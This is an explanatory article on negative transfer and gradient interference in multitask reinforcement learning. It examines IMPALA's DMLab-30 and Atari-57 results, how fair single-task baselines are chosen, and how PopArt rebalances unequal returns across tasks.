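# Negative transfer and gradient interference in multitask reinforcement learning

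## One agent trained on many tasks

Multitask reinforcement learning trains one agent, with one set of weights, to earn reward on several tasks. Such an agent sometimes scores lower on a task than an *expert*, an agent trained only on that task. Researchers call this negative transfer. One suspected cause is gradient interference. Because the tasks share weights, an update computed from one task's data also changes what the agent does on the others, sometimes for the worse.

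The idea of negative transfer originated outside reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) dates the first machine-learning experiments on it to 2005, when Rosenstein and colleagues found that data from an auxiliary task could hurt performance on the target task if the two were too different. The survey deals mostly with supervised learning, where training examples come with their correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives only a score and has to find out by trial which actions raise it.

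### Learning a single game

Pong is one of the Atari video games that researchers use as test tasks. The screen shows two paddles and a ball. At each step the agent receives the screen image and moves its paddle up or down (the *action*). It then receives a numerical *reward* of +1 if the ball has just passed the opponent, −1 if the agent has missed it, and 0 otherwise. The *state* is the situation that the agent acts in. A single image does not fully capture the state because it does not show which way the ball is moving, so designers either feed in the last few images together or use a network with some memory.

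The agent's aim is to collect reward over time, and the usual measure of that is the *return*. In the notation of Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, the return from step $t$ onward is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives 100 steps late is worth about 37% of a point that arrives at once.

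A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Here the policy is a neural network that takes pixels as input and outputs probabilities for "up" and "down". Training changes the network's weights to increase the expected return.

The trouble is that nothing in the game marks a move as right or wrong. The hit that wins a point in Pong may come dozens of frames before the point itself, and the moves in between may have made no difference at all. Policy-gradient methods get round this rather crudely. The agent plays for a while under its current policy and keeps a record. For each action in the record, the training program computes the direction in which to nudge the weights so as to make that action more likely in that state, which is the gradient $\nabla_\eta \log \pi_\eta(A_t \mid S_t)$, with $\eta$ standing for the policy's weights. It multiplies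 this direction by the return that followed and moves the weights a small step along the result:

$$\Delta \eta \propto G_t \, \nabla_\eta \log \pi_\eta(A_t \mid S_t).$$

Training makes actions more likely if they preceded a high return and less likely if they preceded a negative one. Any single update may be wrong, since a good shot followed by a miss becomes less likely even though only the miss lost the point. Over thousands of games these errors tend to average out, because good shots precede won points more often than bad shots do.

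Averaging is slow, though, and a value estimate reduces the need for it. Suppose a strong Pong agent will go on to win by 10 more points if it moves up and by 11 if it moves down, with no discounting, and its policy currently gives each move a probability of one half. One adjustable number sets the policy's preference for "up" through a logistic curve. If the agent happens to move up, the update pushes that number by $10 \times 0.5 = +5$. If it happens to move down, the push is $11 \times (-0.5) = -5.5$. The average push is −0.25, correctly towards "down", but each individual push is at least twenty times as large. If the update first subtracts the average return from this position, 10.5, which is what the value estimate approximates, both moves give a push of exactly −0.25.

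The subtraction is legitimate because the probabilities of all the actions have to sum to one. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient as it was, though a badly chosen one need not reduce the noise. The natural baseline is the *value* of the state, the return that the policy can expect from there, and the amount by which an action beats it is that action's *advantage*. Nobody knows the true values in advance, so an *actor-critic* agent learns them. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second output, $v_\theta(s)$, which training fits to the returns by shrinking the squared error between prediction and outcome. The policy update then becomes

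$$\Delta \eta \propto \bigl(G_t - v_\theta(S_t)\bigr) \, \nabla_\eta \log \pi_\eta(A_t \mid S_t).$$

The critic's estimate can also replace the rest of the return after a limited number of steps, so the agent can learn before the game ends. After training, the agent no longer needs the critic, because the policy alone picks the actions. During training, however, the actor and critic commonly share an underlying network, as in the agent of Hessel and colleagues, so errors in predicting value change the features that the policy relies on.

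### Training on several tasks at once

Training one agent on thirty tasks instead of one takes little extra machinery. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) describes a DeepMind agent in which many programs play and one learns. Each playing program fetches the latest weights, plays a fixed number of steps and puts the record in a queue. The learner draws batches that mix records from many players, computes an update and publishes new weights. It also corrects for records made with slightly outdated weights. For multitask training, the team assigned a fixed number of playing programs to each task and changed almost nothing else. A single update could then use records from both a maze and a round of laser tag. The larger of the two networks had 1.6 million weights, while thirty separate experts of that size would have 48 million in total.

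What the learner minimises is usually a plain sum. A *loss* is a number that training tries to lower; for an actor-critic agent it combines a policy term, which falls as the expected return rises, with the critic's squared error. If task $i$ has loss $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$, where $\theta$ now stands for all the weights, the multitask loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta), \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbf{g}_i, \quad \text{with } \mathbf{g}_i = \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta).$$

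Each $\mathbf{g}_i$ is a *task gradient*, which determines the direction and size of the weight change that one task's data calls for. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient to reduce the loss. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) point out in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that the sum has a practical advantage, because its gradient can be computed in a single backward pass through the network, without computing each task gradient separately. Methods that need the separate gradients use more memory and running time, and this overhead grows with the number of tasks. Because ordinary joint training doesn't compute the task gradients separately, it doesn't show whether they agree.

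Gradients from different tasks can conflict. Suppose a network has one weight and two tasks, with losses $(\theta - 1)^2$ and $(\theta + 1)^2$. Training on the first task alone would lead to $\theta = 1$, and training on the second alone to $\theta = -1$, each with a loss of zero. The sum of the losses is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where each task has a loss of 1. The task gradients there are −2 and +2, so they cancel and training stops. A real network has far more weights and can often avoid this kind of compromise if its input identifies the task, because different weights can then matter in different tasks.

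It matters whether the agent gets a task label. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define a model that receives an encoding of the task along with its ordinary input. A common choice is a *one-hot* vector, a list of zeros with a single one in the position reserved for that task. *Meta-World* (2019), which introduced a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, adapted three standard single-task algorithms to many tasks this way. Espeholt and colleagues gave their model no label. Hessel and colleagues used the label only during training. Their critic had one output per task, and the learner used the task's identity to choose which output to train, but the policy never received it. The trained agent therefore has to infer the task from its observations or from the first few rewards.

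An agent without a task label has to identify the task from its observations. This should be easy on Atari, where the games look very different, but it is harder when tasks look alike. If two tasks start with the same observation but reward opposite actions, the agent cannot do well on both from the first step, however large its network or good its training. The resulting drop in performance comes from missing information, so it should not be attributed to gradient interference.

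Tasks can also share only some of the weights. Kurin and colleagues divide the weights into those that all tasks use, generally the great majority, and those specific to a single task, of which there may be none. Usually, a shared *encoder* turns the input into features, and a small *head* for each task turns those features into outputs.

### Why sharing should help, and why it often did not

Related tasks share structure, so, as *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) puts it, one would expect an agent that learns them together to need less data for each, or to reach a higher final score. DMLab-30, the set of 30 tasks on which the IMPALA team trained, is an example. Its tasks test quite different abilities, including navigation, memory and following instructions in language, but Hessel and colleagues note that all of them use a first-person camera in a three-dimensional world with consistent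 dynamics. Features that pick out a wall or a doorway ought to be useful in every task, as should knowing how to turn and walk.

Training on many tasks may also help exploration, though this is less obvious. An agent has nothing to learn from until it finds a reward, and moving at random can take a very long time to reach one. Teh and colleagues illustrate their method on a small grid world with two rooms joined by a corridor, where each task puts the goal in a different place. Random steps seldom take an agent all the way through the corridor, but once it has learnt to go through for one goal, it finds every other goal on the far side sooner.

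Shared behaviour that speeds up learning on similar tasks can slow it down on different ones. Suppose an agent solves an easy task first, while its other tasks rarely give reward. Teh and colleagues warn that the shared behaviour may settle on whatever solves the easy task before the agent has found any reward in the hard ones, and that the agent may then explore too little ever to find it.

Researchers reported in 2017 that joint training in reinforcement learning often failed to bring the expected benefit and frequently made performance on individual tasks worse. They guessed that gradients from other tasks act like noise, or that one task comes to dominate the rest. Hessel and colleagues described tasks as competing for the limited resources of one learning system, such as its representational capacity. By 2020, according to Yu and colleagues, this difficulty had led to several algorithms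 that trained separate agents first and then combined them by *distillation*, which means training one network to copy the outputs of others. This produces a multitask agent but loses the data savings that were a main reason for training jointly.

Researchers still describe the problem in much the same terms. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Task Guidance, Navigation, and Control via Hypernetworks* (2026) gives an example from robotics. Inspecting an object requires fast, aggressive tracking, while docking requires precise stabilisation, and the shared gradients of such tasks often conflict. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) repeats the view that tasks compete for shared capacity, but its own experiment does not quite fit that view. Restricting an agent to a small shared subspace, which in effect gave the Meta-World tasks fewer dimensions to share, did not hinder multitask learning and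 could even help it.

Joint training does not always hurt performance. IMPALA's jointly trained agent beat its separately trained experts on DMLab-30 but fell far short of them on Atari, where the games differ widely in appearance and mechanics. Kurin and colleagues found similarly mixed results across the literature, with joint training outperforming separate agents in some studies and underperforming them in others. They suspected that differences in how researchers run and evaluate experiments explain part of the disagreement.

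### Two descriptions of the result

Suppose joint training has produced one network that performs thirty tasks at a decent level. It might have learnt either of two quite different things.

The first is *unified competence*, in which the agent uses one shared procedure for every task. The procedure takes a goal and a situation and finds actions that serve the goal. Such an agent would use the same procedure to reach the exit of a maze and to corner an opponent at laser tag.

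The second possibility is that the agent has learned *separate skills*. The network stores a maze behaviour, a laser-tag behaviour and so on, and the situation determines which one it uses, with no common procedure for pursuing goals. These skills may still share a good deal, including the features that detect walls and the ability to walk in a straight line, so we can't tell which description is true just from evidence that tasks share weights or features. We can't tell from good scores on the thirty training tasks either, because both kinds of agent could achieve them.

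The choice bears on a dispute in AI safety about whether training a system on a wide range of tasks produces, by default, an agent that pursues goals in general, including in situations unlike any it trained on. It is natural to expect such an agent if varied training tends to produce unified competence. But if varied training tends to leave separate skills side by side in the same weights, success on many tasks is much weaker evidence that the system has become one.

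## How negative transfer is defined and measured

To say that joint training hurt an agent, one has to know how well it would have done otherwise, and researchers train experts to find out. If the joint agent scores $J_i$ on task $i$ and an expert scores $E_i$, the transfer on that task is

$$T_i = J_i - E_i.$$

Transfer is negative when $T_i$ is below zero and positive when it is above. Zhang and colleagues give a similar definition for supervised learning. Their *negative transfer gap* is the test error of an algorithm that uses data from another source, minus the test error of the same algorithm without those data. A positive gap means that transfer is negative, because the gap measures error rather than score.

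Choosing the expert is harder than doing the subtraction, because the sign of $T_i$ can depend on how much data the expert gets, how large its network is and how carefully it is tuned.

### Choosing a fair expert

Suppose an agent trains on ten tasks, with 100 million frames of each, and scores 40 on one of them. If an expert trained on 100 million frames of that task alone scores 30, transfer is +10. But the joint agent has seen a billion frames in total. If an expert trained on a billion frames of the one task scores 50, transfer relative to that expert is −10. The +10 is relevant to someone who needs all ten tasks, because training ten separate experts would also take a billion frames. The −10 is relevant to someone who needs only one task and can collect a billion frames of it.

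The same difficulty arises with network size. An expert as large as the joint network can use all its weights for one task. If the ten experts together have only as many weights as the joint network, each has a tenth as many and may do worse. Making each expert as large as the joint network is the stricter test of the joint agent, because any shortage of capacity in the joint network then counts against it.

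The comparison between separate and joint training also depends on tuning. Designers fix some settings before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, and a good setting for one task may be a poor one for another. Each separately trained expert can have its own settings, while a joint agent normally uses one set for all tasks. If the aim is to find out what separate training can achieve, the experts should be tuned individually, because that freedom is one of its advantages. If the aim is to isolate the effect of sharing weights, the experts should all use the same settings.

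The division of data among tasks can also affect results. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) studies methods that decide during training which task to practise next. To separate the effect of these decisions from that of shared weights, it runs each method on four small grid-world tasks, once with a shared network and once with a separate network per task. Separate networks can't transfer anything to each other, so any advantage that a method keeps there must come from dividing its data better. The paper's own method, which favours the hardest tasks without dropping the easy ones, needed the least data in both settings. Another method, which concentrated on the hardest task and neglected the rest, learnt slowly with the shared network because it missed much of the help that the easy tasks could have given. A joint agent with a good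 schedule might therefore beat experts for reasons unrelated to transfer.

### How IMPALA learns

Espeholt and colleagues published the training conditions and both IMPALA's and the experts' scores on every DMLab-30 task, so readers can check how much these choices matter in a real case.

IMPALA's learner has often made several more updates by the time a record of play reaches it, so the record shows what a slightly older policy did. Call the older policy $\mu$ and the current one $\pi$. The correction for this delay, *V-trace*, compares how likely the two policies were to take each recorded action:

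$$\rho_t = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(A_t \mid S_t)}{\mu(A_t \mid S_t)}\right).$$

Let $\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma v(S_{t+1}) - v(S_t)$ be the amount by which one step turned out better than the critic's estimate $v$ had predicted. The learner then trains the critic towards

$$v(S_t) + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k \,(\rho_t \rho_{t+1} \cdots \rho_{t+k})\, \delta_{t+k}.$$

If the policy has not changed, every $\rho$ is 1 and the sum reduces to the ordinary $n$-step return, with the critic estimating the rewards after those $n$ steps. If the current policy is half as likely as the old one to take some action, that step and all later ones count half as much. After two such actions in a row, later steps count a quarter as much. The policy update is also multiplied by $\rho_t$.

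The correction made a large difference on some tasks. In single-task training on one laser-tag level, agents reached an average return of 31.3 with V-trace and 5.0 with no correction. But the joint agent and the experts both used V-trace, so it gives neither an obvious advantage.

Espeholt and colleagues tried two networks. The smaller has 1.2 million weights and two convolutional layers, which search an image for the same local patterns at every position. The larger has 1.6 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. For DMLab-30, both also have a memory component that carries information from one step to the next. Each expert used its own full copy of the larger network.

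### DMLab-30

The IMPALA team released DMLab-30 along with the agent. Soyer, Purves and Espeholt (2018), in *Scalable agent architecture for distributed training*, describe its tasks, which include foraging for mushrooms and using keys to open doors, in settings from right-angled mazes to mountainous terrain. Observations and available actions have the same form in every task, so one network can play them all without modification.

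Raw scores on such different tasks are not comparable, so the team converted them to *human-normalised scores*. If random play scores $r_i$ on a task and a human scores $h_i$, an agent that scores $s_i$ gets

$$\frac{s_i - r_i}{h_i - r_i},$$

which puts random play at 0% and the human at 100%. The headline figure is the average over the 30 tasks after cutting any score above 100% down to 100%. The cap stops an agent from making up for failure on many tasks with superhuman play on a few.

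On this measure the joint agent scored 46.5% and the experts 44.5%. For each side, the team tried 24 random combinations of three settings and chose one combination to use across all 30 tasks. This is a fair way to measure the effect of sharing weights, but a less fair test of separate training, because picking the best of the same runs for each task could only have raised the experts' average or left it unchanged. A gain of just two points would have erased the joint agent's lead. The joint agent with the smaller network scored 37.1%, so the choice of network mattered far more than the choice between joint and separate training.

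The team also trained a joint agent with *population-based training*, which tunes the settings while the agents learn. Twenty-four agents train side by side, and the procedure periodically compares one with another. If the other's average score is higher by about five percentage points or more, the weaker agent copies its weights and settings. The procedure then makes small random changes to the settings, whether or not the agent copied anything. The best agent from this population scored 49.4%, which is 4.9 points above the experts. The experts were not tuned this way, so the lead reflects both joint training and better tuning. The joint agent reached 46.5% with the ordinary sweep, so the better tuning may account for more than half of the lead.

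The task-by-task scores are for this better-tuned agent, which beat the experts on 19 tasks, lost to them on 8 and tied on 3. The following table gives some of the larger differences, calculated from the raw scores without the cap.

| Task | Expert | Joint agent |
|---|---|---|
| `natlab_fixed_large_map` | 94% | 29% |
| `rooms_collect_good_objects` | 90% | 58% |
| `lasertag_three_opponents_small` | 61% | 36% |
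| `lasertag_three_opponents_large` | 1% | 23% |
| `explore_obstructed_goals_large` | 32% | 59% |
| `rooms_select_nonmatching_object` | 11% | 39% |
| `language_execute_random_task` | −17% | 28% |
| `language_select_described_object` | 83% | 152% |

On `natlab_fixed_large_map`, for instance, random play scores 2.2 and a human scores 36.9, a gap of 34.7 points. The expert scores 34.7, which is 32.5 points above random play, or about 94% of the gap. The joint agent scores 12.2, which is 10 points above random play, or about 29% of the gap. On `rooms_select_nonmatching_object`, the same calculation gives about 11% for the expert's score of 7.3 and about 39% for the joint agent's 26.1.

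With scores capped at 100%, the joint agent's gains add about 11 points to the 30-task average and its losses subtract about 6, leaving a lead of 4.9 points. The drop on `natlab_fixed_large_map` alone lowers the average by 2.2 points, slightly more than the whole margin between the joint agent and the experts in the matched sweep. On one language task, the joint agent improves on an expert that already scores above 100%, so the cap keeps that gain out of the average.

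Transfer seems to depend on the kind of task. All eight `explore` tasks and all four language tasks gained, while all three `natlab` tasks, which take place in natural-looking landscapes, lost. The loss was 65 points where the map is fixed and 20 to 22 where it varies. Perhaps the expert memorised its one map, and joint training does little to support that knowledge because no other task uses it. This is a guess from three tasks, and the team did not test it.

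The joint agent also lost more often on tasks where the experts did well. It lost on four of the six tasks where experts scored above 80%, but on only one of the nine where they scored below 20%. The laser-tag tasks show a similar pattern. On three of the four, the experts scored roughly zero and the joint agent scored between 4% and 23%. On the fourth, the expert scored 61% and the joint agent fell well short of that. We would expect this pattern if joint training mainly helps an agent find its first rewards, but part of it could be luck. If each score comes from one training run, the tasks where experts did best will include some unusually good runs, and almost any second agent would look worse on those.

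Two of the three ties aren't evidence about transfer, because the experts and the joint agent both scored 0.0. One was on a visual-search task and the other on a task that involves comparing things in sequence. Hessel and colleagues later noticed that some DMLab-30 tasks were impossible with IMPALA's original nine actions, which did not include looking up or down. A joint agent with a richer set of actions scored 58.4% on the test tasks, nine points more than the original agent. This change was again bigger than the one from experts to joint training. These comparisons were among joint agents, so they don't show whether experts would have gained as much from the extra actions.

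Espeholt and colleagues, who built DMLab-30, credit positive transfer for the joint agent's lead over the experts, and Soyer and colleagues repeat this in DeepMind's announcement. Researchers also often cite the benchmark in discussions of tasks that compete with one another, and Hessel and colleagues used it to test a remedy for such competition. Both accounts can be true because $T_i$ is a net figure. A task may gain a great deal from shared features while losing something to interference, so a joint agent can beat every expert and still improve if the interference is removed.

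### Atari-57

Atari-57 consists of the 57 games in the Arcade Learning Environment. Espeholt and colleagues trained each expert on 200 million frames of its game and the joint agent on 200 million frames of every game, 11.4 billion in all. The experts scored much higher than the joint agent, with a median human-normalised score of 191.8% compared with 59.7%, and a mean of 957.6% compared with 176.9%.

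Even so, the paper presents 59.7% as an achievement because it compares the joint agent with experts trained by A3C, an older actor-critic algorithm. A3C had a median of 54.9% when it trained a small network separately on each game, and researchers commonly used that result as a baseline. The joint agent's median is about 5 points above that of A3C's experts but 132 points below that of experts trained with IMPALA's own algorithm and the same large network. Only the comparison with IMPALA's experts measures transfer, because A3C's experts also differ from the joint agent in algorithm and network.

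In Breakout the expert scored 787 and the joint agent 36, and in Boxing they scored 100 and 97. The joint agent did better in a few games. It scored 971 in the racing game Enduro and 21 in Freeway, while the expert scored 0 in both. As with laser tag, joint training helped where the expert had made no progress.

Differences in tuning are unlikely to explain the joint agent's large deficit. The experts all used one fixed set of hyperparameters, which the team had found by tuning A3C with a small network on six of the games, while the joint agent used population-based training with 24 members. If anything, this favoured the joint agent, and tuning each expert separately would probably have widened the gap.

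The difference in available actions is a more serious concern. Each expert could choose only among the actions its own game uses, while the joint agent had to choose among all 18 that the console allows, so that one output layer would serve every game. An agent that explores at random among 18 actions will take longer to find a useful sequence than one with a handful. This handicap has nothing to do with sharing weights between games. Training experts with all 18 actions would show how large it is, but the paper has no such experiment. DMLab-30 avoids this problem because every agent had the same nine actions.

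The remaining explanation, which Espeholt and colleagues suggest, is the variety of the games. Variety is a good reason to expect little positive transfer, since a feature that detects the ball in Breakout has no obvious use in a racing game. It is less clear why variety should cause a large loss. If two games had nothing in common, a big enough network could in principle learn each as well as an expert does, and $T_i$ would be close to zero. A joint agent should end up far below the experts only if something else goes wrong during training or the network is too small. Hessel and colleagues later raised the joint agent's median on the same 57 games to 110.7% by rescaling its updates, so the variety of the games can't explain the whole deficit.

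The contrast between the two benchmarks fits the idea that similar tasks help each other and dissimilar ones do not, but it doesn't isolate similarity as the cause, because the experiments differed in other ways. Atari-57 has nearly twice as many tasks as DMLab-30, and IMPALA played it with a network that had no memory beyond the last four images. The scores were also summarized differently. The capped mean used for DMLab-30 reflects performance on every task below the human level, whereas the median used for Atari-57 depends only on the games in the middle of the ranking.

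### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes single policies as limited by model capacity and liable to negative transfer as tasks become more diverse. This is a reasonable warning, but as a general rule it doesn't fit DMLab-30 very well, because the designers made the tasks as varied as they could and most tasks gained from being trained together.

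More recent Atari results show a smaller gap between multitask and single-task agents than IMPALA's did. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compares ScaleZero, one agent trained jointly on 26 games, with 26 UniZero agents, each trained on a single game. Both learn a model of how the game behaves and use it to plan ahead. ScaleZero had a higher mean human-normalised score but a lower median. The paper takes the higher mean as evidence of net positive transfer and attributes the lower median mainly to a few games that are unusual or hard to explore, such as Private Eye.

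A change in the mean or median score is not an entirely reliable guide to whether most games got better or worse. A handful of very high scores can raise the mean even when scores on most games have fallen, which is why IMPALA capped its scores on DMLab-30. The median barely depends on how badly an agent does on its worst games, so a few failures can lower it only if they move those games from the upper half of the ranking to the lower. If the median fell noticeably, scores near the middle probably fell as well. Counting gains and losses game by game would settle the question, and the DMLab-30 scores allow this.

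*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) plots its results by game. It compares one joint agent with STORM, a single-game agent that also learns a model of its environment, on 26 games with 400,000 environment steps each, and averages five runs. The paper also reports its own rerun of STORM beside the published scores. The repeated runs and rerun baseline make it easier to tell transfer from luck, which IMPALA's single figures do not allow. However, the training budget is about one five-hundredth of the 200 million frames per game that IMPALA had, so the comparison mostly shows which agent learns faster at the start. The laser tag and Enduro results suggest that joint training helps most at that stage. A joint agent that leads after 400,000 steps could therefore fall behind by 200 million.

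In both of these Atari comparisons, the joint agent also has a different architecture from the experts. ScaleZero contains several sub-networks and a mechanism that chooses among them, a design that, according to the paper, keeps the agent able to learn. *Mixture-of-World Models* also uses a modular design. If such an agent beats the single-game baseline, the improvement may come from the new architecture rather than from training on the other games. Comparing the agent with the same architecture trained on one game at a time would separate the two effects.

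## Tasks that dominate because their rewards are larger

A competent agent can expect a discounted return in the thousands in the Atari game Crazy Climber, but only about ten in Bowling, because the games' designers chose different scoring systems. The larger returns give Crazy Climber far more influence over a shared network, even though they don't make the game harder or more important. Hessel and colleagues designed their method, PopArt, to address this imbalance, and its results suggest that unequal returns caused a good part of IMPALA's poor joint score on Atari.

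### Why large returns make large updates

The policy update and the critic update both contain the factor $G_t - v_\theta(S_t)$, the gap between the return and the critic's prediction of it. If every reward in a game were 100 times as large, a critic with the same percentage error would leave gaps 100 times as large, and the same experience would produce a policy update 100 times as large.

Hessel and colleagues trained one agent on all 57 games with their original scores and tracked a running average of the returns in each. The average passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never went above 15 in Bowling. A prediction error of 10% would multiply the policy gradient by about 250 in Crazy Climber and 1.5 in Bowling. If the gradients are otherwise similar in size, Crazy Climber moves the policy about 167 times as far as Bowling does. Capping the size of the combined update doesn't restore the balance,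 because the cap shrinks Bowling's contribution along with Crazy Climber's.

The imbalance can be worse for the critic. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that a network needs larger weights in its last layer to predict larger values. The error is then larger too, and those weights multiply it as it passes back to the lower layers. Doubling the returns therefore doubles the updates to the last layer and quadruples those to the layers below. If Crazy Climber and Bowling each had their own last layer on top of a shared network, their critic updates to the shared part could differ by a factor of 167², or about 28,000.

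Returns depend on how often rewards come as well as on their size, so a task can also dominate because its rewards are more frequent. Suppose two games both give rewards of 1 point, one every 10 steps and the other every 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average return is about 10 in the first game and 0.1 in the second.

Returns also change as the agent improves. In Crazy Climber and Q*bert, the running averages moved across several orders of magnitude during training, and in Q*bert they also fell when the agent's performance temporarily collapsed. A designer therefore can't fix the problem by choosing one divisor per game in advance. Early progress might even reinforce itself, since a game the agent starts to master produces larger returns and so takes a larger share of later updates.

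### Why clipping rewards is not enough

DQN, the DeepMind agent that made Atari a standard test in 2015, handled unequal scores by *clipping* rewards, so that any reward above 1 counts as 1 and any reward below −1 counts as −1. Clipping lets one step size work reasonably well across many games, but it changes the agent's objective. If every score is worth at least 1 point, the agent maximises how often it scores, regardless of how many points each score is worth.

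In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 25, but both count as 1 after clipping, so an agent trained on clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer ghosts. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent trained on the true scores with PopArt learnt to hunt them. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve.

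Training on unclipped rewards doesn't always lead to a better score. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learnt to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor, which makes both agents indifferent to anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead.

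Clipping also fails to equalise the updates, because it doesn't change how often rewards come. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of the 57 games and measured the typical size of its gradients. With the original rewards, the sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude across 95% of the games. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders, and PopArt without clipping reduced it to less than two. The range with clipping is still large enough for a few games to dominate one agent trained on all of them.

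### How PopArt works

PopArt stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". Van Hasselt and colleagues designed it for agents that learn one game at a time. Hessel and colleagues adapted it to actor-critic agents and gave each task its own statistics.

The critic has one output per task. For task $i$, it first computes a normalised prediction $n_i$ from the shared features $f(s)$, and then converts this to the task's own scale:

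$$n_i(s) = \mathbf{w}_i^\top f(s) + b_i, \qquad v_i(s) = \sigma_i\, n_i(s) + \mu_i.$$

The numbers $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are a running mean and standard deviation of the task's returns. Whenever a record of play from task $i$ arrives, the learner averages the returns in it to get $G$ and updates

$$\mu_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu_i + \beta G, \qquad \nu_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu_i + \beta G^2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\nu_i - \mu_i^2}.$$

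With $\beta = 0.0003$, the value Hessel and colleagues used, an old return loses half its influence after about 2,300 more records from the same task.

The learner then trains both the critic and the policy on normalised errors:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \left(\frac{G_t - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(S_t)\right)\nabla_\theta n_i(S_t),$$

$$\Delta\eta \propto \left(\frac{G_t - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(S_t)\right)\nabla_\eta \log \pi_\eta(A_t \mid S_t).$$

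The expression in brackets equals $(G_t - v_i(S_t))/\sigma_i$, so the policy update is the ordinary one divided by the task's standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean in both games, which makes it 500 in Crazy Climber and 3 in Bowling. The errors of 250 and 1.5 then both become 0.5. Dividing all of a game's errors by the same positive number changes how much the game counts relative to the others, but not which policy is best in that game, whereas clipping can change the best policy.

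By itself, a change to $\mu_i$ or $\sigma_i$ would also change $v_i(s)$ in every state, including states where the prediction was already right. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the task's last layer whenever these statistics change. If we omit the index $i$ and mark new values with a prime, the new weights are $\mathbf{w}' = (\sigma/\sigma')\,\mathbf{w}$, and the new constant term, which also corrects for the shift in the mean, is $b' = (\sigma b + \mu - \mu')/\sigma'$.

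Suppose a critic has a single feature, with $f(s) = 2$, $w = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$, so that $n = 1.5$. With $\mu = 100$ and $\sigma = 20$, it predicts a return of $20 \times 1.5 + 100 = 130$. If the mean then rises to 150 and the standard deviation to 40, the uncorrected prediction would jump to $40 \times 1.5 + 150 = 210$. The correction gives $w' = 0.25$ and $b' = (10 + 100 - 150)/40 = -1$. The normalised prediction becomes $0.25 \times 2 - 1 = -0.5$, and the predicted return stays at $40 \times (-0.5) + 150 = 130$. The correction also preserves the predicted return for any other value of the feature.

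Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the correction on a simple prediction problem in which most targets were below 1,024 but every thousandth was 65,535. Normalisation alone made learning faster, but each large target disturbed the network's predictions for the small ones. Adding the correction removed most of that damage.

### Results and controls

Hessel and colleagues trained IMPALA with and without PopArt on Atari and DMLab-30. The Atari figures are medians over 57 games, and the DMLab-30 figures are means with each task's score capped at 100%.

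| Benchmark | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari-57, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari-57, original rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| DMLab-30, test tasks | 58.4% | 72.8% |

The second row is the clearest evidence that unequal returns can ruin joint training. A median of 0.3% means the ordinary agent played at least half of the games about as badly as a random agent. With PopArt, the agent did nearly as well on the original rewards as on clipped ones, so clipping was almost unnecessary.

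The first row shows that returns were still badly unbalanced after clipping. IMPALA's separately trained experts had a median of 191.8%, so PopArt closed about two fifths of the gap between them and the joint agent. The experts trained without PopArt and might have gained a little from it too. When van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with PopArt in agents that each learnt one game, the median difference was only 0.4 percentage points. They used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that PopArt helped the joint agent mainly by balancing the games against one another.

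On DMLab-30, PopArt scored higher in all three repetitions of the experiment. Both agents trained on squashed rewards, with positive rewards capped at 5 and negative ones shrunk to at most 0.3 in size. Differences in the size of individual rewards therefore probably explain little of the 14-point gain. More of it presumably came from differences in how often tasks give rewards and how well the agent plays each task.

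PopArt gives the critic a separate output for each task, and those extra weights alone might have improved performance. To check, Hessel and colleagues trained an agent with separate outputs but no normalisation. It did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA on Atari, with and without clipping, so the extra weights don't explain the gain. This is expected, because separate outputs don't change the factors of 250 in Crazy Climber and 1.5 in Bowling.

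The other control is the richer action set, which raised the DMLab-30 baseline by about nine points without PopArt. Part of the apparent limit on joint training was therefore a lack of suitable actions. Both DMLab-30 scores in the table come from agents with the richer set. The gap between PopArt's 72.8% and the original IMPALA's 49.4% includes those nine points, so it overstates the effect of normalisation.

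Adding an auxiliary task that trains the network to predict how its actions change the image improved both agents. PopArt still led by about 10 points, most of its earlier advantage, so better visual features evidently don't solve the problem of unequal returns.

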